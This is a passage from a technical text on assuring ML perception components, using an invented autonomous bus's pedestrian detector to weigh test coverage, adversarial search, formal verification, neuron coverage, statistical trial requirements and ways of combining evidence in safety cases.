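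The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of features. If the bus's developers describe each scene by five features, such as weather and light, with three values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. There are only 90 combinations of values for two features, and each scene covers 10 of these, so a modest test set can include them all. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a measure of this type to find gaps in a test set. Developers can also use the measure to decide what to collect next, but somebody has to discard implausible combinations, such as sun with snow and a rainbow.

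A test set that covers every pair can still be unrepresentative, because fog may be as common in it as clear air. The developers can correct for this by keeping a separate miss rate for each condition and weighting the rates by the operational profile, as in the earlier calculation for dusk. This works only for conditions they listed. If the detector fails on people carrying large umbrellas and nobody listed umbrellas, neither the stress test nor the weighted average will reveal the problem.

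Using simulation also requires assuming that the detector reacts to a generated scene as it would to a real one. Simulated people may have crisper outlines than real people, or walk in a way that makes them unusually easy for the network to recognise. To check this, developers can film a dummy on the route, rebuild the same scenes in the simulator and compare the detector's results on each pair. Comparing only the totals is risky because the detector could miss 5 of 100 dummies in both versions but miss different ones. The simulator would then be a poor guide to what causes a miss.

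### Search for failures

Developers can also let a program look for inputs on which the component fails. A common method for image networks is projected gradient descent. It starts from an image x with the correct label y and looks for a small change δ that solves

maximise L(h(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where h is the network and L measures how wrong its output is. The program calculates which way to shift each pixel to increase the error, takes a small step, trims any shift larger than ε, and repeats. People call an altered image that fools the network an adversarial example, and often cannot see what has changed.

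Sahu and Carlan propose a broader search, borrowed from conventional software testing. The tester names a class of defect, such as sensitivity to noise or a missing combination of conditions, and collects or generates inputs likely to expose it. If the component's score falls on the new inputs, the tester keeps them and moves on to another class. The score fell in both case studies, on stop signs and on railway tracks. Sahu and Carlan take this drop as a sign that the added data are good. However, almost any harder images would lower the score, so the drop does not show that the failures would matter on a road or a railway.

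Search is very good at finding faults, and each realistic failure gives engineers something concrete to repair. But its samples are unrepresentative by design. If a search on the bus's detector makes 1,000 attempts and finds 200 failures, that does not mean the detector's miss rate is 20%, because all 200 may be versions of one situation that occurs once a decade.

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the detector may be good or the search may be weak. Developers can test the search by giving it a detector with a known fault, such as one trained on data without any wheelchair users. If the search misses that fault, finding nothing wrong with the real detector is little evidence that the detector is good. The kind of search also matters, because testers who look only for adversarial examples may overlook failures on ordinary but tricky inputs that no attack would generate,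 as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

### Formal robustness verification

A verifier tries to prove that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, can alter the network's answer. Many verifiers calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates again. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. A proof covers every permitted change, which no amount of testing could do.

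Burton and colleagues examined an early method of this sort. They accepted that its analysis was sound within each region, but pointed out that it covered only the regions around particular images, so the results depended heavily on the choice of images. They also found it unclear how the size of the permitted change related to performance under the contract, or how to extrapolate the result to the whole input domain.

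The tools have since become much stronger, but the criticism still applies for images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among 13 verifiers. One task used a network with 138 million parameters, and its hardest version allowed changes to all 150,528 values in an image. Other networks were deliberately small. The two vision transformers, a type now common in image recognition, had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The verifiers had up to 100 seconds per image to prove that changing each colour value by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual scale, could not alter the answer. The competition included only a simplified form of object detection.

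*LipSSD* (2026) reports that formal verification does not yet work for large detection models and datasets. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier methods could verify only the local robustness of image-based detectors, meaning their robustness around a given image.

Suppose a verifier succeeded on 900 of 1,000 test images from the bus. The developers would then know that faint sensor noise cannot hide the pedestrian in any of those 900 images. The proofs don't cover tomorrow's images, which will differ from all of these by far more than one step per colour value. A wet coat or a drop of water on the lens also changes an image by far too much for the proofs to apply.

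Proofs can cover more of the domain when a component has fewer inputs and engineers can state in advance what its output should be. In one of the competition's tasks, from Collins Aerospace, a network estimates how much life an aircraft part has left. Some of the properties to be proved require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges, but developers of a pedestrian detector have no such ranges.

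A proof also assumes that the network on the vehicle computes the same results as the mathematical one. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result very close to the limit may change with the hardware or software. The clearest sign that a proof is wrong is an input inside the proven region on which the deployed network fails. Disagreement between two verifiers is another sign. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

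### Structural coverage

Programmers have long measured what share of a program's code their tests run. This measure is useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The hope was that a test suite with higher coverage would exercise more of the network's behaviour and therefore expose more faults.

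*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) raised doubts about coverage, citing experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100% and observing that unusual failures can remain after that. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported that adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere in the space that the coverage measures divide into cells, while natural inputs were sparse. They suggested that testers who seemed to find faults by raising coverage had probably found them because they were also searching for adversarial examples. Li and colleagues described the work as a preliminary exploration.

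A much larger study followed. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to two standard attacks that rewarded them for activating more neurons. With eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images. They then compared coverage with three properties of the suites, in 64 results for each property:

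| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is strong evidence against generating tests to raise coverage. It is less relevant to measuring the coverage of images collected on a street, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless. They also counted only successful attacks as defects.

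Researchers responded with better measures, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many of them. One of these, Neural Coverage (NLC), dates from 2023 and uses no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that it can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the value, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

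Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models and added a control that many earlier studies lacked. They started with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly and added altered versions that caused errors. For the control, they added inputs with similar alterations that did not cause errors, and coverage rose almost as much. One coverage measure, which counts neurons with outputs outside their usual range, rose on Llama-2 from 0.450 to as much as 0.675 when the added inputs caused errors. For models of Llama-2's type, this measure rose by an average of 0.221 with errors and 0.216 without. Over all measures and models, the difference was about 0.3 percentage points. The measures were better at detecting variety, and behaved as they should in 26 of 33 cases for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another.

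Low coverage may indicate that the test images are too alike, but high coverage is not evidence that the detector works. Whether coverage is low also depends on the settings. On the same test inputs, plain neuron coverage of Llama-2 was 97% with a threshold of 0.25 and 37% with 0.75. A developer who wants to cite coverage in a safety case should first show, for that component, that test suites with higher coverage find more of the failures that matter.

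### Inspecting internal features

Engineers can also look inside the network to see what it responds to. Burton and colleagues tried this on a pedestrian detector. They trained the small image network SqueezeNet on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in city streets, and then looked for feature maps that responded to the lower half of the body. A feature map is a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network has detected a learned pattern.

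They used 383 test images from Munich and counted a map as active for the lower body if its average value in the lower part of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole image. Then they masked the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected and measured again. In the ten maps they report, activation fell from 80–85% to 5–25%, with the steepest fall from 84.63% to 5%.

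The experiment is good evidence that these maps respond to visible legs. It also gives a reason to doubt the test set. If few of its pedestrians have hidden legs, a detector that depends on legs could still score 98%. Burton and colleagues note that even if the set contains enough such pedestrians, a count of misses would not show what caused each one.

But the experiment does not establish that the network had a fault, so it does not show that the test set missed one. Burton and colleagues give no detection rates with and without the mask, and the network still finds the woman in the one masked example they print. Other maps may respond to heads and shoulders and make up for the loss. The researchers also chose these maps because the maps responded to lower bodies, so a weaker response was to be expected when lower bodies were masked, and they report no comparison with masked upper halves.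 The mask also doesn't look much like a real obstruction, such as a pram or a parked car.

The bus's developers could settle the matter by testing the detector on images of 1,000 pedestrians whose legs are hidden by real objects and 1,000 fully visible pedestrians at similar distances. If the detector missed 20 in each group, its reliance on legs would seem to do little harm. If it missed 20 of the visible pedestrians and 120 of those with hidden legs, the developers would have found a dangerous fault and would know which images to add to the training and test data.

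De Candido instead examines the list of numbers that a network computes for each input just before its output. He argues that a good network should place similar situations in compact clusters, and uses this criterion to compare designs that predict lane changes. An input far from every cluster is then a reason to reject the network's output. The clusters are evidence of safety only if networks with more compact clusters make fewer dangerous errors, which the approach assumes.

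Inspection therefore contributes mainly by suggesting what to test. The table sets all six techniques against the four questions.

| Technique | Faults | Relevance | Representativeness | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing | Finds common faults, may miss rare or systematic ones | Good if the metric matches the harm | Good only if the data match the place of use | To similar conditions, as far as the sample size allows |
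| Stress and simulation testing | Finds faults in the conditions that developers thought of | Good on real scenes; simulated ones need checking against them | Poor until weighted by the operational profile | To the listed conditions only |
| Search for failures | Very good | Failures are real, but their number is not a rate | Poor by design | None |
| Formal robustness verification | Finds only faults that the permitted changes cause | Unclear | Depends on the chosen images | To every input in the proven region, and no further |
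| Structural coverage | Poor | Poor | May show that test inputs are too alike | None |
| Inspection of internal features | Suggests where faults may be | Unknown without a further test | Depends on the images inspected | None without further tests |

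## How much test data a numerical claim needs

The target for the camera detector on the invented bus is 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, depending on how much the lidar helps. Each target requires a minimum number of trials. A trial is one encounter with a pedestrian, and the detector fails the trial if it doesn't report the pedestrian in time.

### Tests without a failure

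If the detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Developers who want to claim that the miss rate is below p choose n so large that a detector with a rate of p or worse would seldom get through. For 95% confidence, it may do so at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

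The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Target | Trials needed with no miss | Time at 10 encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 300,000 hours |

One bus would have to drive day and night for 34 years to reach about 300,000 hours. A hundred buses running ten hours a day would take 300 days, and the detector would have to stay unchanged during that time.

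It may be easier to change the rest of the system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, describe an example from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could take over. The regulators accepted this figure on other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and later tests with representative demands supported it at a high confidence level.

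The 95% means that software with too high a failure probability has at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. If 990 of 1,000 candidate detectors miss 1 person in 1,000 and the other 10 miss only 1 in 100,000, about 50 of the worse detectors would pass a test of 2,995 trials, along with nearly all 10 of the better ones. About five out of six detectors that passed would fall short of the target.

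### When the detector misses somebody

A single miss doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. With k misses, developers have to add up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the one they saw:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. Statisticians call the resulting limit an exact binomial bound. For the first target, one miss raises the requirement from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. Two misses raise it to about 6,290 and three to about 7,750. Developers can also solve the formula for p. One miss in 2,995 trials supports only a claim of about 1.6 in 1,000. The limit of fewer than 149 missed stop signs in 100,000 images, which Kläs and colleagues used, also comes from a binomial bound, but at a confidence level of 99.99%.

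The developers have to choose the plan before they start. If they intend to stop at 2,995 trials but carry on to about 4,740 whenever they see one miss, a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 becomes more likely to pass, with its probability rising from 5% to about 7.6%. Testing many versions and releasing whichever one passes is worse. With 20 versions that each miss 1 in 1,000, each tested on fresh data, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

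A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 1 person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for a true failure probability of about half the target, and limits the chances of both wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting that hypothesis. For the bus, a test that allows 12 misses in about 19,440 trials would pass a detector that misses 1 in 2,000 about 82% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 only 5% of the time. The developers therefore run more than six times as many trials to reduce the risk of rejecting a good detector.

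After a miss, they will probably want to repair the detector. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss an earlier result on what to do with the old trials. It is more cautious to keep them all, including the failure, and assume that the repair made no difference than to discard them and start counting again. Even this assumption may be too optimistic for a neural network, because retraining can introduce errors on inputs that the old version handled correctly.

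### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics can answer the question people usually have in mind, which is how probable it is that this particular detector meets its target. The assessors first describe their beliefs about the unknown miss rate q with a probability distribution, called a prior. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

q^(a−1) (1 − q)^(b−1).

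The numbers a and b set the shape of the Beta distribution. After k misses in n independent trials, the updated beliefs also follow a Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b.

If a and b are both 1, all miss rates from 0 to 1 are treated as equally likely before testing. After n trials without a miss, the probability that the rate is above p is then (1 − p)^(n+1). The first target needs 2,994 trials, one fewer than before. For 99% confidence the number is 4,602, which Bishop and colleagues also give. The two methods agree closely here, but the flat prior is unlikely to match anyone's beliefs, because it gives a 50% chance that the detector misses more than half of all pedestrians.

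Priors based on experience can differ in ways that are hard to notice. Salako and Zhao compare three Beta priors that all have a mean failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The priors give 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the true probability is no higher than that. So assessors can agree on the expected failure probability and still disagree, before any testing, about how confident to be in the claim.

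### Rare conditions inside an average

Suppose that the bus's detector gets through all 2,995 trials and that 5% of them took place at night in the rain. That is about 150 trials. The same formula gives

(1 − p)^150 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0198.

The night-rain trials alone are therefore consistent with a miss rate of nearly 2%, about 20 times the target. The overall claim doesn't rule this out either, because a detector that misses 2% of people in night rain and nobody at any other time has an average miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000.

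If the contract includes a separate guarantee for night rain, the developers need 2,995 trials in those conditions. Collecting them on ordinary journeys would take 59,900 encounters. Testing on wet nights would be quicker, but the developers would then have to keep those trials separate, or weight them, when calculating the overall rate.

Good results in one condition may not carry over to another. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied lidar car detectors on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Their system discards any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. They chose the threshold in one condition to keep the share of wrong detections among the rest within a limit, then applied it unchanged in another. When they counted each frame as an independent trial, the data showed that some limits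 no longer held when the threshold was transferred from near to far objects, or from clear weather to rain. A standard score for how well the uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not fall in the rain, so it gave no warning of the problem. Where a transferred threshold stayed within the limit, it also discarded most of the correct detections.

### What the trials must be like

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that people mark the results correctly, and that the trials follow the operational profile.

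Frames from one drive are a clear example of dependent trials. If a recording shows 30 pedestrians in 100 images each, a detector that finds the person in every image has succeeded 3,000 times. But if misses tend to repeat across images of the same person, the recording provides only about 30 independent trials, which support a miss rate below about 10%. Those 3,000 successes would support a rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the images were independent trials.

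Patel and Jung counted trials in two real datasets. When they counted each continuous recording as one trial, instead of each frame, neither dataset had enough trials to establish any of their target limits. They also no longer had evidence that some thresholds had failed in new conditions, so they could not tell whether those thresholds had failed or held.

Separate encounters can also be dependent, for example if the same commuter in the same dark coat crosses the road every evening. Salako and Zhao use a model in which a failure changes the chance that the next trial fails. In this model, developers need about 6,000 failure-free trials for the first target if half of the bus's misses are followed by another miss, and about 30,000 if nine in ten are. If every trial has the same result as the one before, trials after the first add no evidence.

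Assessors rarely know how dependent their trials are. Salako and Zhao therefore examined what happens when assessors slightly doubt that trials are independent, with a 5% belief that failures cluster and another 5% that they alternate with successes. As failure-free trials accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run of successes looks suspicious. The tests may be too easy, or whoever checks the results may be overlooking failures. Doubt about alternating results made no noticeable difference. The fall towards zero is a worst case, since the assessors have not ruled out even the strongest clustering. In practice, assessors should check for easy tests and overlooked failures before adding more trials.

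The effect of wrong labels depends on which errors they hide. If labelers overlook half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, 2,995 trials without a recorded miss can't support a claimed miss rate below 2 in 1,000. The same could easily happen when another neural network supplies the labels, because the two networks may have the same weaknesses.

For some components, even a careful person cannot tell from the record what the right output was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a vehicle from making a planned manoeuvre. If the monitor steps in and nothing bad happens, assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. The study also covers logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. Even assessors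 who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

A correct count can be irrelevant if the operational profile is wrong, and reweighting cannot correct for situations the trials left out. If 1 in 100 encounters in service involves somebody on an electric scooter and the trials included none, the detector could miss every scooter rider. Its miss rate would then be at least 1 in 100, ten times the first target, however many pedestrians it had found in the trials.

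### Weighting local robustness by the operational profile

Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled input by also testing the network on many small variations of it. Their reliability model divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and combines two estimates for each cell:

failure probability = Σ wᵢ eᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The weights come from the operational profile and the error shares from local robustness tests.

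The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues choose the size by measuring how close inputs with different labels come to each other in the existing data. They then estimate the weights by smoothing the distribution of the collected data. They estimate each cell's error share by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting how many the network gets wrong. If a cell contains inputs with different labels, they assume that the network always fails there. They then add up the weighted errors and calculate how uncertain the total is.

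On the artificial problem with points in a square, the model estimated 0.49%, below the ordinary test error of 1.8%. On two more problems of the same kind, it estimated 0.83% against a test error of 8.0%, and 0.52% against 0.79%. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. But they also assume that their data represent the operational profile, which means the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity. The nearly tenfold difference on the second problem is therefore a reason for concern.

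One possible cause is how the model treats cells that contain no labelled data. It takes the network's own majority answer in such a cell as the correct label, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the model counts no errors. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption if there are regions where the network does very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs in those regions.

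The stated uncertainty also needs checking. For the first problem, the estimate is 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%. However, the paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and its results table lists a variance of 0.000004, which would give a bound of about 0.88%. The published bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation and the table mislabels it as the variance.

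Images have far too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each handwritten digit into 8 numbers and each small CIFAR-10 photograph into 16. They estimate the operational profile from the compressed data and test robustness only around a random selection of images. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to make a network more robust. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure probability.

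They also tried the method on two robots. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognised six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, adversarial training again improved the estimate. For a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. These comparisons suggest that the method can reveal a trade-off that test accuracy alone would not show. They don't establish that its failure probabilities are correct, which would require comparing them with failures in long operation.

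For the bus, the method has the same limit as formal verification, because a thousand variations of one photograph still show the same person in the same coat.

### Taking the worst prior

A full Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, and assessors can seldom justify one. They may have good reasons to be 90% confident that a failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, but no reason to choose a particular shape for the rest of the distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs they can justify. It gives the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could produce after updating on the test results.

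This caution can require much more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples from 2025, the assessors want a probability of about 99% that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a flat prior over the probability of failure per demand, they need 4,602 earlier demands without a failure. In the conservative version, they specify only how much of that prior's probability lies in each of three ranges: up to 1 in 1,000,000, from there up to 1 in 10,000, and above that. They then need 46,861 demands without a failure. If one failure has occurred, the totals are 9,229 demands with the flat prior and 52,320 with the conservative version.

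The result depends heavily on where the ranges' boundaries are set. If the upper end of the middle range is above about 2 in 10,000, no number of successes after a single failure is enough. This is because the worst prior can put all the belief in that range at its upper end, where the software isn't good enough, and further successes cannot move that belief. Salako and Muhammad regard this as a correct warning that the assessors' beliefs are too vague to support the claim. The worst prior also depends on the question, so a prior that is cautious for a bound on the failure rate may not be cautious for a prediction about the next 46 demands.

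### From confidence to risk

Assessors often have no more than a claim and a level of confidence in it. Bishop and colleagues work out the risk that this supports. Let the claim be that the failure probability is at most p, and let x be the doubt, the probability that the claim is false. In the worst case consistent with these two numbers, the failure probability is exactly p if the claim is true, and the system always fails if it is false. The probability that it fails on the next demand is therefore at most

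p(1 − x) + x.

Doubt adds directly to the risk. Someone who is 99.91% confident in a claim of 1 in 10,000 has a doubt of 0.0009, and the bound is

0.0001 × 0.9991 + 0.0009 ≈ 0.001.

So even this very strong confidence supports a claim of only 1 in 1,000. Holding a claim of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence supports a claim of only about 1 in 20, which hardly anyone would accept as enough to put a bus on the road.

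The bound is so harsh because it allows for a system that always fails, and a single success rules that out. Bishop and colleagues therefore calculate how it changes with later failure-free trials. They start with a claim of 0.5 in 1,000. The entries are the worst-case failure probabilities per 1,000 demands:

| Later trials without a failure | 90% confident at the start | 95% confident | 99% confident |
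|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Fifty trials bring a large improvement only because the assessors already had strong grounds for confidence. Those grounds must come from evidence other than these trials, or the trials would be counted twice. The worst case never falls below the original 0.5 in 1,000, however many trials succeed.

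The worst case can fall further if the assessors think that the software may be free of faults. If they are 99% confident in the claim and 90% of their belief is that the software has no faults, 100 successes bring the worst case down to 0.08 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues have in mind very simple programs with some formal verification, and nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a pedestrian detector never misses anyone.

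Assessors may instead be able to argue that the failure rate would not be disastrously high even if the claim were false. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) assume a worst plausible failure rate for that case instead of certain failure. In their example, assessors have 99% confidence in a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000,000,000, and the rate would be at most 1 in 1,000 if the claim were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

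The same difficulty applies to the bus without a lidar. Suppose its detector never misses anyone if the claim is true, and misses only 2 people in 100 if it is false. To support a target of 1 miss per 1,000,000 people, the assessors would still have to be 99.995% confident in the claim, including their assumptions about labels, independence and the people the bus will meet.

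## Combining several kinds of evidence

One test seldom gives assessors enough confidence, so most assurance cases combine several results. Sometimes a claim follows only if every step of the argument holds, so each extra step lowers confidence. In other arguments, each line of evidence, called a leg, supports the claim by itself. The claim then keeps some support even if one leg fails, and adding legs usually raises confidence.

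### Steps that must all hold

Suppose that the argument for the invented bus has ten steps, such as "the labels are correct" and "the test route resembles the real one", and that the assessors are 99% confident in each. If their doubts about the steps are independent, they can multiply:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

If assessors don't know how the doubts are related, they can add them. Ten doubts of 1% give a total doubt of at most 10%, which leaves at least 90% confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives nearly the same result because the doubts are small. With ten steps at 90% confidence each, multiplying gives 35%, but the doubts add up to 100%, so adding them guarantees no confidence above zero.

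Overlapping doubts raise confidence in this kind of argument as a whole. If one mistake would invalidate all ten steps and nothing else could invalidate any of them, confidence in the whole would be 99%, the same as in each step. Multiplying the confidence in each step gives an exact result, even if the steps are not independent, when the assessors judge each step assuming that the earlier ones hold.

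Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both rules but no longer do so for general use. The results fall as the argument grows and hardly reflect how it works. For a claim that covers several separate situations, they now propose a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%:

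0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

They multiply this by 99%, their confidence that the three parts cover everything without overlapping, and get 89.6%.

An average of this kind suits a claim about one situation picked at random, but not a claim that must be true in every situation. If the assessors of the bus are 95% confident that the detector meets its target by day, and equally confident about dusk and night, the average is 95%. But their confidence that it meets the target in all three could be as low as 85%.

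### Legs that each support the claim

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood note that people have long used different lines of thought to guard against mistakes, as in the proverb that two heads are better than one. Some standards apply this idea to software. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) cite a British defence standard that suggested an argument with one leg based on logical proof and another on statistical testing.

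For the bus, one leg could be street trials with real pedestrians, and the other closed-track trials with dummies, in the mix of conditions the bus will meet. Suppose the assessors think each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound, meaning that it gives no good reason to believe the claim. The claim loses its support only if both legs are unsound.

| How the doubts are related | Calculation | Remaining doubt |
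|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 2 of the 5 percentage points are shared | 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.03 | about 2.1% |
| Fully dependent | the same 5% counts for both | 5% |

In the middle row, the same firm labelled the recordings for both legs, and 2 percentage points of each leg's doubt concern its labels. Bad labels would undermine both legs. More work on the track leg would barely help, since cutting its separate doubt from 3% to 1% would still leave a total doubt of 2.03%. If a second firm checked the labels and the shared doubt fell to 0.5%, the total would drop to about 0.6%.

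Before combining two legs, assessors should list what each one assumes and look for assumptions they share. Two legs often rely on the same labels. They may also use the same estimate of how often people walk at dusk, or the same engineers' idea of which situations are dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle dependence differently. In their example, developers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. They are 95% confident from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a further 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough, to get 89.5%.

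That is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If dependence is the only worry, the calculation is too harsh, because two fully dependent legs still support the claim as well as the better one does. Weighting the two cases gives

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

Many useful results are not separate legs of the argument. A robustness proof, for example, can strengthen a step within another leg, but it could not support the claim by itself if the trials turned out to be worthless.

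### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright showed that an extra favourable leg can in principle lower confidence, which cannot happen in any of the calculations with legs so far except the last multiplication by 90%. They modelled a system that is supposed to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The first leg is a long series of tests without a failure, judged by an oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct). The second is a formal verification that the program matches its specification.

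The oracle or the specification may be wrong, and if one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification against a wrong specification.

The second leg often helps. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12% and the two together left 4.5%, although simply multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. Another example came out very differently:

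| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each result raises confidence by itself, but adding the verification to the tests makes the doubt almost 90 times as large, because hardly any program in this example is flawless. Fewer than 1 in 100 would pass verification against a correct specification, while all would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and the 10,006 successful tests may have passed only because the oracle missed failures.

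The same thing could happen to the invented bus. Suppose a program labels all the recordings, and there is a 1% chance that it overlooks every pedestrian the detector overlooks. If it does, any detector passes both the street test and a very hard stress test. Otherwise, a good detector always passes the street test but passes the stress test only 1 time in 20, and a weak detector fails both.

| Possibility | Before testing | After passing the street test | After passing both |
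|---|---|---|---|
| Labels right, detector good | 49% | 98% | 71% |
| Labels right, detector weak | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels wrong, detector good | 0.5% | 1% | 14.5% |
| Labels wrong, detector weak | 0.5% | 1% | 14.5% |

Confidence that the detector is good rises from 49.5% to 99% after it passes the street test, then falls to 85.5% after it also passes the stress test. Passing the stress test alone would have raised confidence from 49.5% to 85.5%. A surprisingly good result, like a suspiciously long run of successes, is a reason to check the labels.

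Littlewood and Wright do not say how often this happens with real experts and systems. They concede that some of the beliefs in their example look unrealistic, including near certainty at the outset that the specification is correct. They also found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, provided that each result raised it alone. But their example shows that assessors cannot work out the combined confidence from the two separate figures without also knowing what the legs have in common.

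### Subjective logic and the traffic-sign study

Subjective logic is a calculus for opinions that leave room for ignorance. An opinion divides a total weight of 1 among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. Someone who has seen r results in favour of a claim and s against it can calculate

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no results, all the weight is on uncertainty, which shrinks as results accumulate. Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, usually with parameters r + 1 and s + 1.

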